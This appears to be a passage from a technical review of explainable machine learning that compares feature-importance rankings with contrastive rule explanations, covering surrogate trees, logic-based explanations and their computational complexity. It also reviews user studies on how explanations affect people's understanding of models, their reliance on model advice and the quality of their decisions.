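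One test of DeltaXplainer compared two models trained on electricity market data, the second after a fixed amount had been added to some features in the later records. DeltaXplainer described the models' disagreements with an average of 7.5 rules. The models disagreed on 86 percent of the cases these rules covered, and the rules covered 82 percent of all disagreements.

DeltaXplainer shows where two models disagree but not how each one reaches its decision. One could train a separate surrogate tree for each model and compare their rules, but *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reports that this produces very long lists of rules. Even when two models behave alike, their trees may use different tests in a different order, and every overlap between leaves with different labels adds another rule.

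Their solution is a joint surrogate tree. Starting at the root, the algorithm chooses each test to suit both models. The tree splits into a separate branch for each model only when at least one model needs no more than one further test to finish sorting its cases. In 26 comparisons on 13 data sets, the joint trees described the differences between models with an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for separate trees. The rules were about equally precise, but the joint trees' recall (the share of real disagreements they found) was 23 percent lower in relative terms.

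Subtracting the rules for two classes would have the same problem if the rules came from separate trees, because many of the differences would come from how the trees were built. A foil tree avoids this because the rules for the fact and the foil come from the same tree. However, each foil has its own tree, so differences between the answers for two foils are harder to interpret.

### What rankings still do better

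A list of rules can grow much longer than a feature ranking, which has one entry per feature however complicated the model is. When Rida and colleagues shuffled feature values in the electricity data instead of shifting them, the disagreements between the models were scattered, and an unrestricted tree needed about 550 rules with nearly nine conditions each. Only 55 percent of the cases those rules covered were real disagreements. Requiring each rule to cover at least a tenth of the training cases reduced the list to fewer than three rules, and 60 percent of the cases these covered were real disagreements.

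ReasonX's results show a similar trade-off. On the income data, allowing the global surrogate five levels of tests instead of three raised its fidelity from 0.921 to 0.948, but also raised the number of contrastive rules per input from 4.3 to 14.4.

Even a single rule can be hard to read. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) prints LORE's raw rule for a loan applicant whom a model classified as a bad risk. Seven of its ten conditions describe what the applicant is not. The program had turned each category into a column of zeros and ones, so "purpose = new car > 0.78" means that the loan is for a new car. Another condition, that the loan is not for a radio or television, follows from that one. Similarly, one condition is that the applicant has been in their job for less than a year, and another is that they have not been in it for seven years or more.

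Rules can also change when the data change slightly. A tree-learning program chooses one test at a time, so if two features separate the classes almost equally well, a few cases can decide which one it tests first. Every later test depends on that choice. Haldar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a slight change at the root can produce a very different tree. In the iris data, for example, a tree needs only petal length or petal width to pick out the setosas, and chance may decide which one it uses, whereas a SHAP ranking can show both if the model being explained uses both.

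The ReasonX researchers give a milder example, in which they trained a tree on each half of the income data. For the same person, both trees used the same features, but one required a capital gain above 5,095.5 dollars for a high-income prediction and the other required more than 5,119, so a gain just above the first threshold would not meet the second.

LORE's explanations can vary even when the model and the input stay the same, because it generates its cases at random. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times on each input and measured how much the features in the resulting rules overlapped. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features. For neural networks and support vector machines, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the data set. Anchors, a rule-based method from the developers of LIME, scored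 between 0.32 and 0.79. The measure ignores thresholds, so two rules count as identical if they use the same features with different thresholds.

Later work on LORE addressed this weakness. In 2024, Guidotti and several of the same colleagues published a new version intended to give "stable and actionable" explanations. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, describe an extension of LORE that combines several explanatory models to make the explanations more stable.

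None of these studies measured the stability of both rankings and rules. Rankings can vary too, since LIME also generates its cases at random. The stronger arguments for rankings are that their length is predictable and that they can include features a tree leaves out because another feature provides the same information. Rankings are also easier to use with images, whereas LORE and ReasonX were designed for tables of data.

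### Combining rules with rankings

Cappuccio and colleagues' tool, also called FIPER, displays a SHAP ranking next to a LORE rule. Each row shows one feature's attribution and the distribution of its values in the data, with the applicant's value marked. If the rule has a condition on that feature, the tool highlights the range the rule allows. Users can also hide the features that the rule does not use.

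For the applicant classified as a bad risk, the state of their bank account and their housing ranked highest. The raw rule uses both features, since it requires that the applicant does not own their home and rules out two states of the account. But Cappuccio and colleagues write that the rule includes neither feature, and the display highlights only length of employment, the purpose of the loan and age. The display appears to have dropped all seven negative conditions, so shortening the rule caused much of the apparent conflict between the ranking and the rule.

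Fifteen data science students each used FIPER, LORE's raw text and a tidier version of that text to answer questions about three rules. They had to identify each rule's features, its most important condition and any conditions that did not matter to the prediction. They made fewer errors with FIPER but took longer, and ten of them liked it best. All three displays contained the rule and only FIPER had charts, so the test cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the charts. No display showed a ranking without a rule.

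Kozielski and colleagues use the ranking earlier, while building the rules. They argue that researchers usually check whether a surrogate gives the same answers as the model, but not whether it relies on the same features. An ordinary rule-learning program adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever most improves the rule, and then removes unnecessary conditions. Their version also receives a ranking of the features by importance to the model, so that the rules use features the model relies on. It can produce rules for a whole model or for a single input, including rules that lead to a different class. They evaluated it on 30 data sets, measuring how well the rules agreed with the model on both the most important features and the answers.

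Such guidance could help with features that matter only in combination, like the two that must match. A program that adds one condition at a time may start with an irrelevant feature, but SHAP's attributions would point it to the right pair.

However, a ranking for the predicted class alone can also make the program start with an unhelpful feature. In the earlier linear example, following either class's ranking would make it start with x₁, which does not help separate A from B. Ranking the features by their difference attributions would avoid this.

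## What logical proof shows: exact differences between two classes' rules

Foil trees and LORE estimate a model's rules from a sample of cases, so their rules can be wrong. For some models, researchers can instead write the decisions as logical formulas that hold without exception. A program can then work out exactly what separates two classes, and researchers can prove that its answers have certain properties.

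### A formula for each class

A class formula is a logical statement that is true of exactly the inputs a model puts in one class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, treats any classifier as a set of such formulas, one per class, with every input satisfying exactly one of them. For a decision tree, the formula for a class combines all the paths that lead to it. The bank that considers both income and debt (in thousands of euros) has three:

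- refusal: income at most 20
- small loan: income above 20, and either income at most 40 or debt above 10
- large loan: income above 40 and debt at most 10

A tree compares a numeric feature, such as income, with only a few thresholds. In one of Darwiche's examples, the thresholds are 18 and 40 for age, and 25, 27 and 30 for body mass index (BMI). Two people whose values fall into the same ranges get the same answer, so infinitely many possible inputs reduce to 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of ranges.

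The approach also covers random forests, Bayesian networks and some neural networks, but their formulas are harder to produce. Darwiche mentions random forests in which a single feature has thousands of ranges. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) deals with Bayesian networks with more than two classes.

### Three formulas in place of two lists

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) answers "why P but not Q?" with three formulas: a fact part that marks P, a foil part that marks Q, and a shared part. Their total length, counting every occurrence of each condition, must be as short as possible. If several answers tie for shortest, the one with the longest shared part is chosen.

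For the question "why a small loan and not a large one?", the formulas are:

- shared part: income above 20
- fact part (small loan): income at most 40, or debt above 10
- foil part (large loan): income above 40 and debt at most 10

This answer contains five conditions. Moving "income above 20" into the fact part would shorten the shared part but leave the total at five.

The definitions draw on Lipton's account of contrastive explanation. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of a cat and a dog. Neither can fly, so flight does not belong in the parts that distinguish them, but it may belong in the shared part because it separates both from crows.

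The framework includes several versions of the contrastive question:

| Problem | Given | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global contrast | Two classes | The fact and shared parts together are true of exactly the inputs in the fact class, and the foil and shared parts of exactly those in the foil class |
| Minimal separator | Two classes | The shortest single formula that is true of every input in the fact class and of none in the foil class |
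| Contrast between two inputs | Two inputs in different classes | The fact and shared parts are true of one input and guarantee its class, and the foil and shared parts do the same for the other |
| Counterfactual contrast | One input and a foil | The fact and shared parts are true of the input and guarantee the fact, while the foil and shared parts guarantee the foil |
| Counterfactual difference | One input and a foil | As in the row above, but the fact and shared parts must describe the input completely |

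The contrast between two inputs is closest to Lipton's comparison of Smith, who had paresis, with Jones, who did not. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues similarly study why one individual in a database of logical facts belongs to a category when another does not. The two counterfactual problems cover the more common situation, where there is only one real case.

A minimal separator can be much shorter than a global contrast. For refusals and small loans, the separator is "income at most 20", which is true of every refusal and no small loan. It does not need the upper limit of 40 thousand that the foil tree gave.

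Printing the shared part also keeps conditions that foil trees would remove. In the earlier example, where two features must match, a counterfactual contrast for the input (1, 1) can change the second feature to 0 and list "the first feature stays at 1" in the shared part. However, changing the first feature and keeping the second gives an equally short answer, and the definition does not favour either one.

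### A pelican that is not a seagull

Geibinger and colleagues use an example with birds to show that the two counterfactual problems can have different answers. One formula classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. The other classifies it as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The question is why a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing is a pelican and not a seagull.

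The counterfactual difference is the smallest set of changes that would make this bird a seagull. It already has a white body and webbed feet, so it would only need to be small and have no pouch. The answer also lists all the bird's other features, although the pouch alone makes it a pelican.

The counterfactual contrast gives the shortest reasons. The bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. This explanation has four conditions, while one using the white body and webbed feet would have five, even with both in the shared part. Choosing the shorter explanation therefore means making three changes to the bird instead of two.

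Both answers are correct, but they serve different purposes. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the counterfactual difference, while someone who wants to know how the model tells two classes apart may prefer the shorter reasons.

### Why every condition ends up in the right part

Geibinger and colleagues divide the global contrast into a fact part, a foil part and a shared part. Each part is a list of clauses that must all hold, and a clause is either one condition or several joined by "or". They prove that every clause in the fact part is true of all inputs in the fact class and false for at least one input in the foil class. The reverse holds for the foil part, and every clause in the shared part is true of all inputs in both classes.

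The last claim follows from the definition, since both classes must satisfy the shared part. To prove the claim about the fact part, suppose it contains a clause that is also true of the whole foil class. There are three possibilities:

- If the clause is also in the foil part, one copy in the shared part could replace both, which would make the answer shorter.
- If it is already in the shared part, deleting it from the fact part would make the answer shorter.
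- If it is in neither, moving it to the shared part would keep the total the same but lengthen the shared part.

Each possibility contradicts the assumption that the answer was the best one. The same argument works for the foil part.

Some inputs in the foil class may still satisfy a single clause in the fact part, but none satisfies the fact part as a whole, because an input that satisfied all three parts would belong to both classes.

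The theorem covers every possible combination of feature values. A feature ranking offers no such guarantee, and it cannot show that a feature is shared at one threshold but separates the classes at another. A surrogate trained on sampled cases can list such thresholds, but even if it agrees with the model on those cases, it may still disagree on others. LORE's recommended changes often failed to change the model's predicted class, whereas a change that satisfies both the foil and shared parts always changes the prediction to the foil, because the two parts together logically imply it.

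All this requires the model's own class formulas. If the formulas come from a surrogate tree, the proof applies only to the surrogate, and the explanation can still be wrong about the model.

### Versicolor against virginica

Geibinger and colleagues tested their framework on three data sets, which covered irises, wine and glass. For each, they trained a decision tree, randomly picked two classes and one flower, wine or piece of glass, and calculated the global contrast and both counterfactual answers. The tree was the model being explained, not a surrogate for another model.

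The iris formulas use four conditions to distinguish versicolor from virginica. Condition p₁ is "petal length at most 2.45 cm", p₂ is "petal length at most 4.75 cm" and p₃ is "petal width at most 1.65 cm". The paper does not define p₄. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

| Part | Published formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | ¬p₁ | The petals are longer than 2.45 cm |
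| Versicolor | (¬p₂ ∨ p₃) ∧ (p₂ ∨ p₄) | If the petals are at most 4.75 cm long, they are at most 1.65 cm wide. If they are longer, p₄ holds |
| Virginica | (¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) ∧ (p₂ ∨ ¬p₄) | If the petals are at most 4.75 cm long, they are more than 1.65 cm wide. If they are longer, p₄ does not hold |

Petal length appears in both the shared part of the rules and the parts that differ. Versicolor and virginica both need petals longer than 2.45 cm, which separates them from setosa. The tree uses a second threshold, 4.75 cm, to choose a further test. It tests petal width for shorter petals and p₄ for longer ones. Either species can fall on either side of this threshold, so it does not separate them by itself. A ranking gives petal length only one position per class, which cannot describe both uses.

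The randomly chosen flower is a versicolor that satisfies ¬p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, so its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. Both counterfactual answers change only the width, and the flower would be a virginica if its petals were wider than 1.65 cm. But the paper says it would have been a virginica if its petals had been longer than 4.75 cm. By the published formulas, it would still be a versicolor, because p₄ holds. As with the dialogue about foil trees, the error is only in the description of a correct calculation.

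The formulas also treat p₁ and p₂ as unrelated, although petals of at most 2.45 cm are also at most 4.75 cm. Suppose someone asks why a virginica with petals 5.5 cm long is not a setosa. The tree requires only p₁ for a setosa, so the counterfactual difference makes p₁ true and leaves p₂ false. The result is a flower with petals both at most 2.45 cm and longer than 4.75 cm. Adding "if p₁, then p₂" to the setosa formula would prevent this. The problem does not arise in Darwiche's logic, because petal length would be a single variable with three ranges.

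A clause shared by two classes is true of both, but the model does not necessarily use it to recognise both. In the wine data, the shared part requires two further conditions to hold whenever a condition p₁ does. This constrains wines in the fact class, but wines in the foil class never satisfy p₁, so they meet the requirement automatically.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Formal explainability, the field that derives explanations from a logical description of a model, has its own definition of a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of answer:

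- An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the model's answer, whatever values the other features take.
- A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features that can change the answer if they take other values while the rest stay fixed.

"Minimal" means here that no feature can be left out, not that no other explanation has fewer features.

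Their example uses the textbook's tree for predicting whether someone reads a post. The post is short, starts a new thread and has a known author, so the tree predicts "reads". One AXp is that the post is short and the thread is new. Another is that the post is short and the author is known, because the tree predicts "reads" for such a post in both new and old threads. Ignatiev and colleagues mistakenly call the first AXp the only one.

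Applying their main theorem would have revealed the second AXp. The theorem states that every AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, meaning it contains at least one feature from each CXp and no unnecessary features. The reverse also holds. In the example, the CXps are {length} and {thread, author}, because the prediction changes if the post is long, or if the thread is old and the author unknown. Their minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, are the two AXps.

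*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some abductive explanation (AXp), which answers "why?", exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation (CXp), which answers "why not?". The answers to the two questions therefore involve the same features overall. They differ in how the features combine, which a list of features cannot show.

By default, a CXp also does not answer a question about a particular foil, because it allows a change to any other class. For the applicant who earns 30 thousand euros, owes 15 thousand and gets a small loan, the only CXp is {income}, because a low enough income would lead to a refusal. This does not help an applicant who wants a large loan, which would require both income and debt to change. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that one can easily adapt the definition to a specific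 class. The CXp for a large loan is then {income, debt}, but it still gives no thresholds.

Darwiche describes a way to include thresholds. In the example with age and BMI, the tree answers "yes" for someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28. An explanation limited to the person's own ranges can only repeat them: an age of at least 40 and a BMI from 27 up to 30. If wider ranges that include the person are allowed, the explanation becomes "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27, or age at least 40 and BMI at least 25". This more general reason shows how far each value could move without changing the answer.

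Geibinger and colleagues prove that their counterfactual difference includes a version of the CXp. If the foil is "any other class" and the input is fully specified, the changed features make up a CXp of the smallest possible size. For the post, that CXp is {length}. Their framework also gives the reasons for both classes and contrasts whole classes, which CXps cannot do because they always start from one input.

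Formal explanations can also produce rankings. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) scores features by how many of the smallest answer-changing alterations become impossible when those features are fixed. In the paper's example, the CXps {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} account for one, four and two such alterations. Splitting each count equally between the two features in its CXp gives 2.5, 1.5 and 3 for features 1, 2 and 3, and the Shapley scores are proportional to these numbers. These scores have a firmer logical basis than SHAP values, but they still give only one number per feature.

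### The cost of an exact answer

Exact answers can take a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, and an explanation has to hold for all of them.

Computer scientists place a problem in the class NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP in levels. Second-level problems involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test for every possible case. Here, the question is whether there are three formulas, no longer than a given limit, that are correct for every input. Even checking proposed formulas may be very hard, because a single exception among billions of inputs would make them wrong.

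Geibinger and colleagues prove that the global contrast, the minimal separator and the contrast between two inputs are complete for the second level, so they are as hard as any problem there. For the global contrast, the proof uses a P that no input satisfies, so the foil and shared parts must be the shortest formula equivalent to Q. Finding such a formula was already known to be complete for this level. The two counterfactual problems are equally hard even when each part must be a plain list of conditions. The paper leaves open how hard their general versions are.

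These results concern arbitrary formulas, and the problems can be easier for decision trees. Checking that a list of conditions guarantees a class only requires following every branch the conditions leave open. The counterfactual problems with plain lists are therefore in NP when the class formulas come from a decision tree.

Finding CXps for a tree is easier still. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, when features have two values, an algorithm can find all the CXps for an input in polynomial time, so the work grows at most as a fixed power of the tree's size. For each path to the other class, the algorithm lists the features on which the input departs from the path. It then discards any list that contains every feature of a shorter list. LORE selects its counter-rules in a similar way.

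Geibinger and colleagues' case studies are small. The iris tree is four tests deep and the other two are three deep, and each set of formulas has four to seven conditions. The researchers used answer set programming, in which one describes the solution in logical rules and a general-purpose program searches for it. The paper reports no running times. The answers also grow quickly. The global contrast for the glass data has no shared part and 16 occurrences of conditions, although the tree is only three tests deep.

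### Asking for explanations in a query language

Instead of writing a new algorithm for each kind of explanation, one could write each question in a general query language, as with a database. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier language of this kind, FOIL ("first-order interpretability logic"), can't express enough and takes too much computation. The name is unrelated to the foil of a contrastive question.

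FOIL cannot express whether an AXp has the fewest possible features, even for decision trees. The proof uses a model that outputs "yes" if every feature in at least one of two blocks is 1. When all the features are 1, the two blocks are the only AXps, and the smaller block is the shortest. But a FOIL query has a fixed number of quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is", so if the blocks are large enough, it cannot distinguish two blocks of equal size from two that differ by one feature.

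FOIL can also express questions that are too hard to answer in practice. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some FOIL query is at least as hard to evaluate as any problem in that level, even for decision trees.

Arenas and colleagues designed a language, ExplAIner, to solve both problems. It can compare how many features two explanations use, but it restricts how queries combine "for every" with "there is". For decision trees and some more general models, a program can answer any given ExplAIner query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which determines whether a logical formula can be true. The language can express AXps, CXps and the smallest change that alters a prediction.

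ExplAIner covers only models with two classes and features with two values, so a user cannot directly ask why an applicant got a small loan and not a large one when refusal is also possible. Its queries also range over sets of fixed feature values, not over formulas. A user can ask which values guarantee that a flower is a versicolor, but cannot directly ask for a rule such as "if the petals are at most 4.75 cm long, they are at most 1.65 cm wide".

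## Experiments with people: rankings, rules and thresholds

A proof can guarantee that a rule is correct about a model, but only an experiment can show whether people who read the rule understand the model better. Such experiments measure four different things:

- Preference is which explanation people like best or find clearest.
- Understanding is whether they can name the feature that decided an output, predict the output for a new input, or change an input so that the output changes.
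- Reliance is how often they follow the model's advice, right or wrong.
- Decision quality is how often their own final decisions are correct.

An explanation can improve one of preference, reliance and decision quality while harming another. If a bank's staff find an explanation convincing and therefore approve every loan the model recommends, preference and reliance go up, but decision quality falls whenever the model is wrong.

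### People prefer contrastive answers

The user study in Robeer's thesis compared contrastive explanations with non-contrastive ones. The 121 participants found the contrastive explanations easier to understand, more informative and closer to how they make decisions themselves. They also preferred these explanations overall and were more willing to act on the decision. In the thesis's computational tests, the contrastive explanations were about a fifth as long as the others. If the lengths differed as much in the user study, participants may have preferred the contrastive explanations just because they were shorter.

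In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested the same contrast on a different kind of system. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague who has a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers using its own. Like a foil tree, the method leaves out whatever the two options share.

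Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers increased trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. However, giving explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

People also give shorter explanations when they have a rival class in mind. Eberle and colleagues asked people to mark the words in a text that justified its class, either on its own or in contrast to a rival class. They marked fewer words when contrasting, about four on average. For similar classes, such as dentist and surgeon, the words they chose were also more specific to the class. The result shows what people consider relevant to a contrast when they explain a class themselves, but the study didn't test how well they would understand someone else's explanation.

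None of these three studies compared rules with rankings.

### Insulin doses: naming the feature without predicting the advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested contrastive rules on people, three years after van der Waa and a partly different team proposed foil trees. Participants without diabetes imagined having the disease and needing to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system advised a higher or a lower dose than usual. One group saw contrastive rules, which gave the threshold at which the advice would change. A second saw two examples, one from each side of that threshold. A third saw no explanation, and none of the groups saw a feature ranking.

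The researchers wrote the system's rules and the explanations themselves, so the explanations were perfectly faithful. Six features affected the dose, each in only one direction. Three others (water, caffeine and mood) had no effect. The table shows the thresholds in the study's two experiments.

| Feature | Effect on dose | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | More than 1 unit |
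| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Illness | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Diarrhoea and nausea |
| Sleep | Higher | Less than 6 hours | Less than 6 hours |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above 3 | Above 4 |

The first experiment tested understanding. Its 45 participants saw 18 situations, each described by three features, along with the system's advice. Two of the groups also saw an explanation for each situation. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each, they predicted the advice and named the feature that would decide it.

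People who had seen rules named the deciding feature significantly more often than either other group, but they were not significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264). The paper prints the same test statistic for both results. That statistic would imply a p-value far below 0.001, which doesn't match the second result, so one of the two printed statistics must be a copying error.

The task may have been too easy to show a larger benefit. Even without explanations, participants named the deciding feature almost 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Many people could probably guess that exercise calls for less insulin. But participants who had seen explanations said these were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. A rule for one case gives one threshold, and participants had to combine many rules to work out how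 the whole system behaved.

The group with rules also rated their understanding higher than the group without explanations did. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant correlation with how well they named the deciding feature (r = 0.19). Asking people whether an explanation helped them understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

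Van der Waa and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lim and colleagues, in which rules helped people understand a system, especially when the rules explained why the system did something rather than why it didn't do something else. This suggests that a foil does not always make a rule more useful.

### Tree rules against linear weights

The most direct comparison of rules with numbers for each feature comes from Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. They then explained each network with two surrogates, a decision tree two or three tests deep and a linear formula with a positive or negative weight for three or all six features.

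These explanations were global, unlike a foil tree's rules or LIME's weights, so each participant saw the same tree or weights for every input. The weights also included signs and sizes, which a ranking would have left out.

The researchers first watched 24 students use the explanations and asked them to think aloud. They identified seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
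| Predict the output | Weights | Roughly multiply the values by the weights and add up the results |
| Predict the output | Weights | Judge which values look high or low and remember which way each feature counts |
| Predict the output | Rules | Follow the tree from its first test to a leaf |
| Change the output | Weights | Calculate how far the total must move, then divide by one feature's weight |
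| Change the output | Weights | Estimate by feel how far to move an influential feature |
| Change the output | Rules | Move a feature across the threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Change the output | Either | Repeat a change made in an earlier trial |

The second strategy depends on signs. One student predicted mushroom types mainly by remembering that width counted toward one type and height toward the other. This student would have learned from an unsigned ranking only that both features mattered.

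The main experiment had 340 participants, not counting 300 others whom the researchers excluded for failing a comprehension test. One group saw rules, another saw weights, and a third, called "hybrid", saw one or the other at random in each trial. The study therefore did not test showing both together, as Cappuccio and colleagues' tool does. In the first session, participants predicted the network's output 40 times, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In the second, they tried 40 times to change the output by altering one feature.

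Neither kind of explanation was better overall, but rules helped more with the mushroom network. While they could see the explanation, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time using rules and 65.6 percent using weights. Guessing would give 50 percent. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the less linear relationships in the mushroom data and partly to a slightly smaller tree. This fits the calculated examples, in which rules were most useful when a class depended on a range or a combination of features.

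Rules were harder to remember than weights. When the explanation was hidden, accuracy in the group with rules fell from 78.7 percent on mushrooms and 74.8 percent on wine to 63.9 percent on both. Accuracy in the group with weights did not change significantly, and on wine it was 72.3 percent from memory.

In the second session, participants had to find a change that would produce the other class, which is closer to a contrastive question. On wine, 26.8 percent of the changes succeeded in the group with rules, compared with 43.6 percent in the group with weights, even though rules state the thresholds. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

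A likely reason is that the surrogate's thresholds differed from the network's. The surrogates agreed with the networks on 90 percent of the inputs in the experiment, but people who used rules made smaller changes, probably because they tried to move a feature just past the threshold they remembered. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how participants reason. In its simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the surrogate's boundary was often some distance from the network's. The changes that LORE's rules recommended often failed in the same way.

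The simulations also suggest that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 percent of the trials in the second session. This strategy was quick but the least successful. The figure is an estimate from the computer model, not a count from participants' reports.

Earlier experiments also gave conflicting results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one in which rules from Anchors helped people predict a model's outputs more precisely and with less effort, and a broader one in which LIME's weights helped more than rules did. Their own results suggest that some of this conflict may come from differences in the data and the task.

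### Following advice that is wrong

In the second insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested reliance and decision quality. The system now had three incorrect thresholds (see the table above), so its advice was right only two-thirds of the time. At 28 °C, for example, the heat was a reason for a higher dose, but the system did not count it because its threshold was 31 °C. Another 45 participants made 18 decisions and learned after each whether they had been right. They then made 30 more with the advice and any explanation in view, but without feedback.

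The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct decisions (p = 0.192), although people could in principle have used the rules to catch the errors. Someone who saw the system's threshold of 31 °C and remembered being wrong at 28 °C could have worked out that the threshold was too high.

People did follow the advice more often when they saw an explanation (p = 0.049 for rules, p < 0.001 for examples). The two styles of explanation did not differ significantly. The result for rules is fragile because the researchers excluded one person in that group, who followed the advice only a third of the time, and they report that this exclusion affected the outcome.

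Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, studied similar decisions about loans and included importance scores. They trained a random forest on a Dutch bank's records to predict the outcome of applications. Each of the 179 participants then judged the same four applications, two that the model predicted correctly and two that it predicted incorrectly. They decided on each application once after seeing only the prediction and again after seeing an explanation.

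There were three styles of explanation, and each participant saw only one:

- LIME's importance scores listed the features that influenced the prediction.
- A rule from Anchors gave conditions under which the model makes the prediction.
- Counterfactuals from DiCE showed how the applicant's details could differ so that the prediction would change.

The rules here were Anchors rules, which differ from the kind that foil trees produce. An Anchors rule describes the fact but not what would lead to the foil. A counterfactual shows what would lead to the foil by giving an example, but it doesn't include the threshold.

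The researchers told half the participants that the model was 96 percent accurate and the other half that it was 63 percent accurate. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of four. Someone who always agreed with the model would get two right.

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | Importance scores | 2.14 | 2.21 |
| 96 percent | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 |
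| 96 percent | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| 63 percent | Importance scores | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| 63 percent | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 63 percent | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 |

With both halves combined, only counterfactuals significantly increased the number of correct decisions, by an average of 0.31 (p = 0.002). Most of this gain came from people who believed the model was 63 percent accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that these people examined the explanations more critically.

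Chae and colleagues compared each group's decisions before and after the explanation but did not test whether the gains differed between styles, so this result does not show that counterfactuals work better than the other styles. Among people who believed the model was less accurate, the average gain was 0.45 with counterfactuals and 0.32 with importance scores, a difference of about an eighth of a decision.

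Importance scores made people agree with the model less often, by 0.27 decisions on average (p = 0.025). This was not necessarily harmful, because two of the four predictions were wrong and people had agreed with more than three of them before seeing any explanation. The average number of correct decisions rose in both groups that saw importance scores, though not significantly.

People were most satisfied with rules and found them the easiest to understand, but rules did not measurably improve their decisions. Only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, although people were least satisfied with them.

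The researchers in this study added applicant details such as income and credit score, and generated half of the values at random, without regard to the outcome. The data, as well as the model, could therefore have misled a participant who sensibly took a low income as a warning sign.

### House prices: importance scores against ranges

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, came closest to comparing thresholds with importance scores. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Participants saw one of the following:

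- no explanation
- SHAP scores for the features
- a point counterfactual, which described one version of the house that the model would value at 50,000 less
- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature that would have the same effect

An interval resembles a rule because it has a lower and an upper limit. But the model predicted a price, not a class, so people could not compare rankings or rules for two classes.

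In the first part of the experiment, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation for each of 20 houses and estimated the house's true price. The table shows how each explanation changed the size of their errors compared with no explanation, on a standardised scale and after adjusting for gender, education and age.

| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
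| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation. The abstract says that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other types, but the paper reports no significant differences among the explanation types. The gap between intervals and point counterfactuals is 0.041, a third of the gap between point counterfactuals and no explanation, and even that larger gap was not significant. The data are compatible with intervals being better, but also with all three types helping about equally.

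The abstract also calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that each person tried every condition, but according to the rest of the paper, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition. That makes the comparison less precise than a within-subjects design would, because differences between the people in each group add noise.

Röber and colleagues treat smaller errors in the first part as a sign that people understood the model. But a participant could have made small errors by copying the model's prediction, without understanding how the model arrived at it. The second part tested understanding more directly by asking participants to estimate what the model would predict for 20 more houses, without showing them a prediction or explanation. The groups did not differ significantly.

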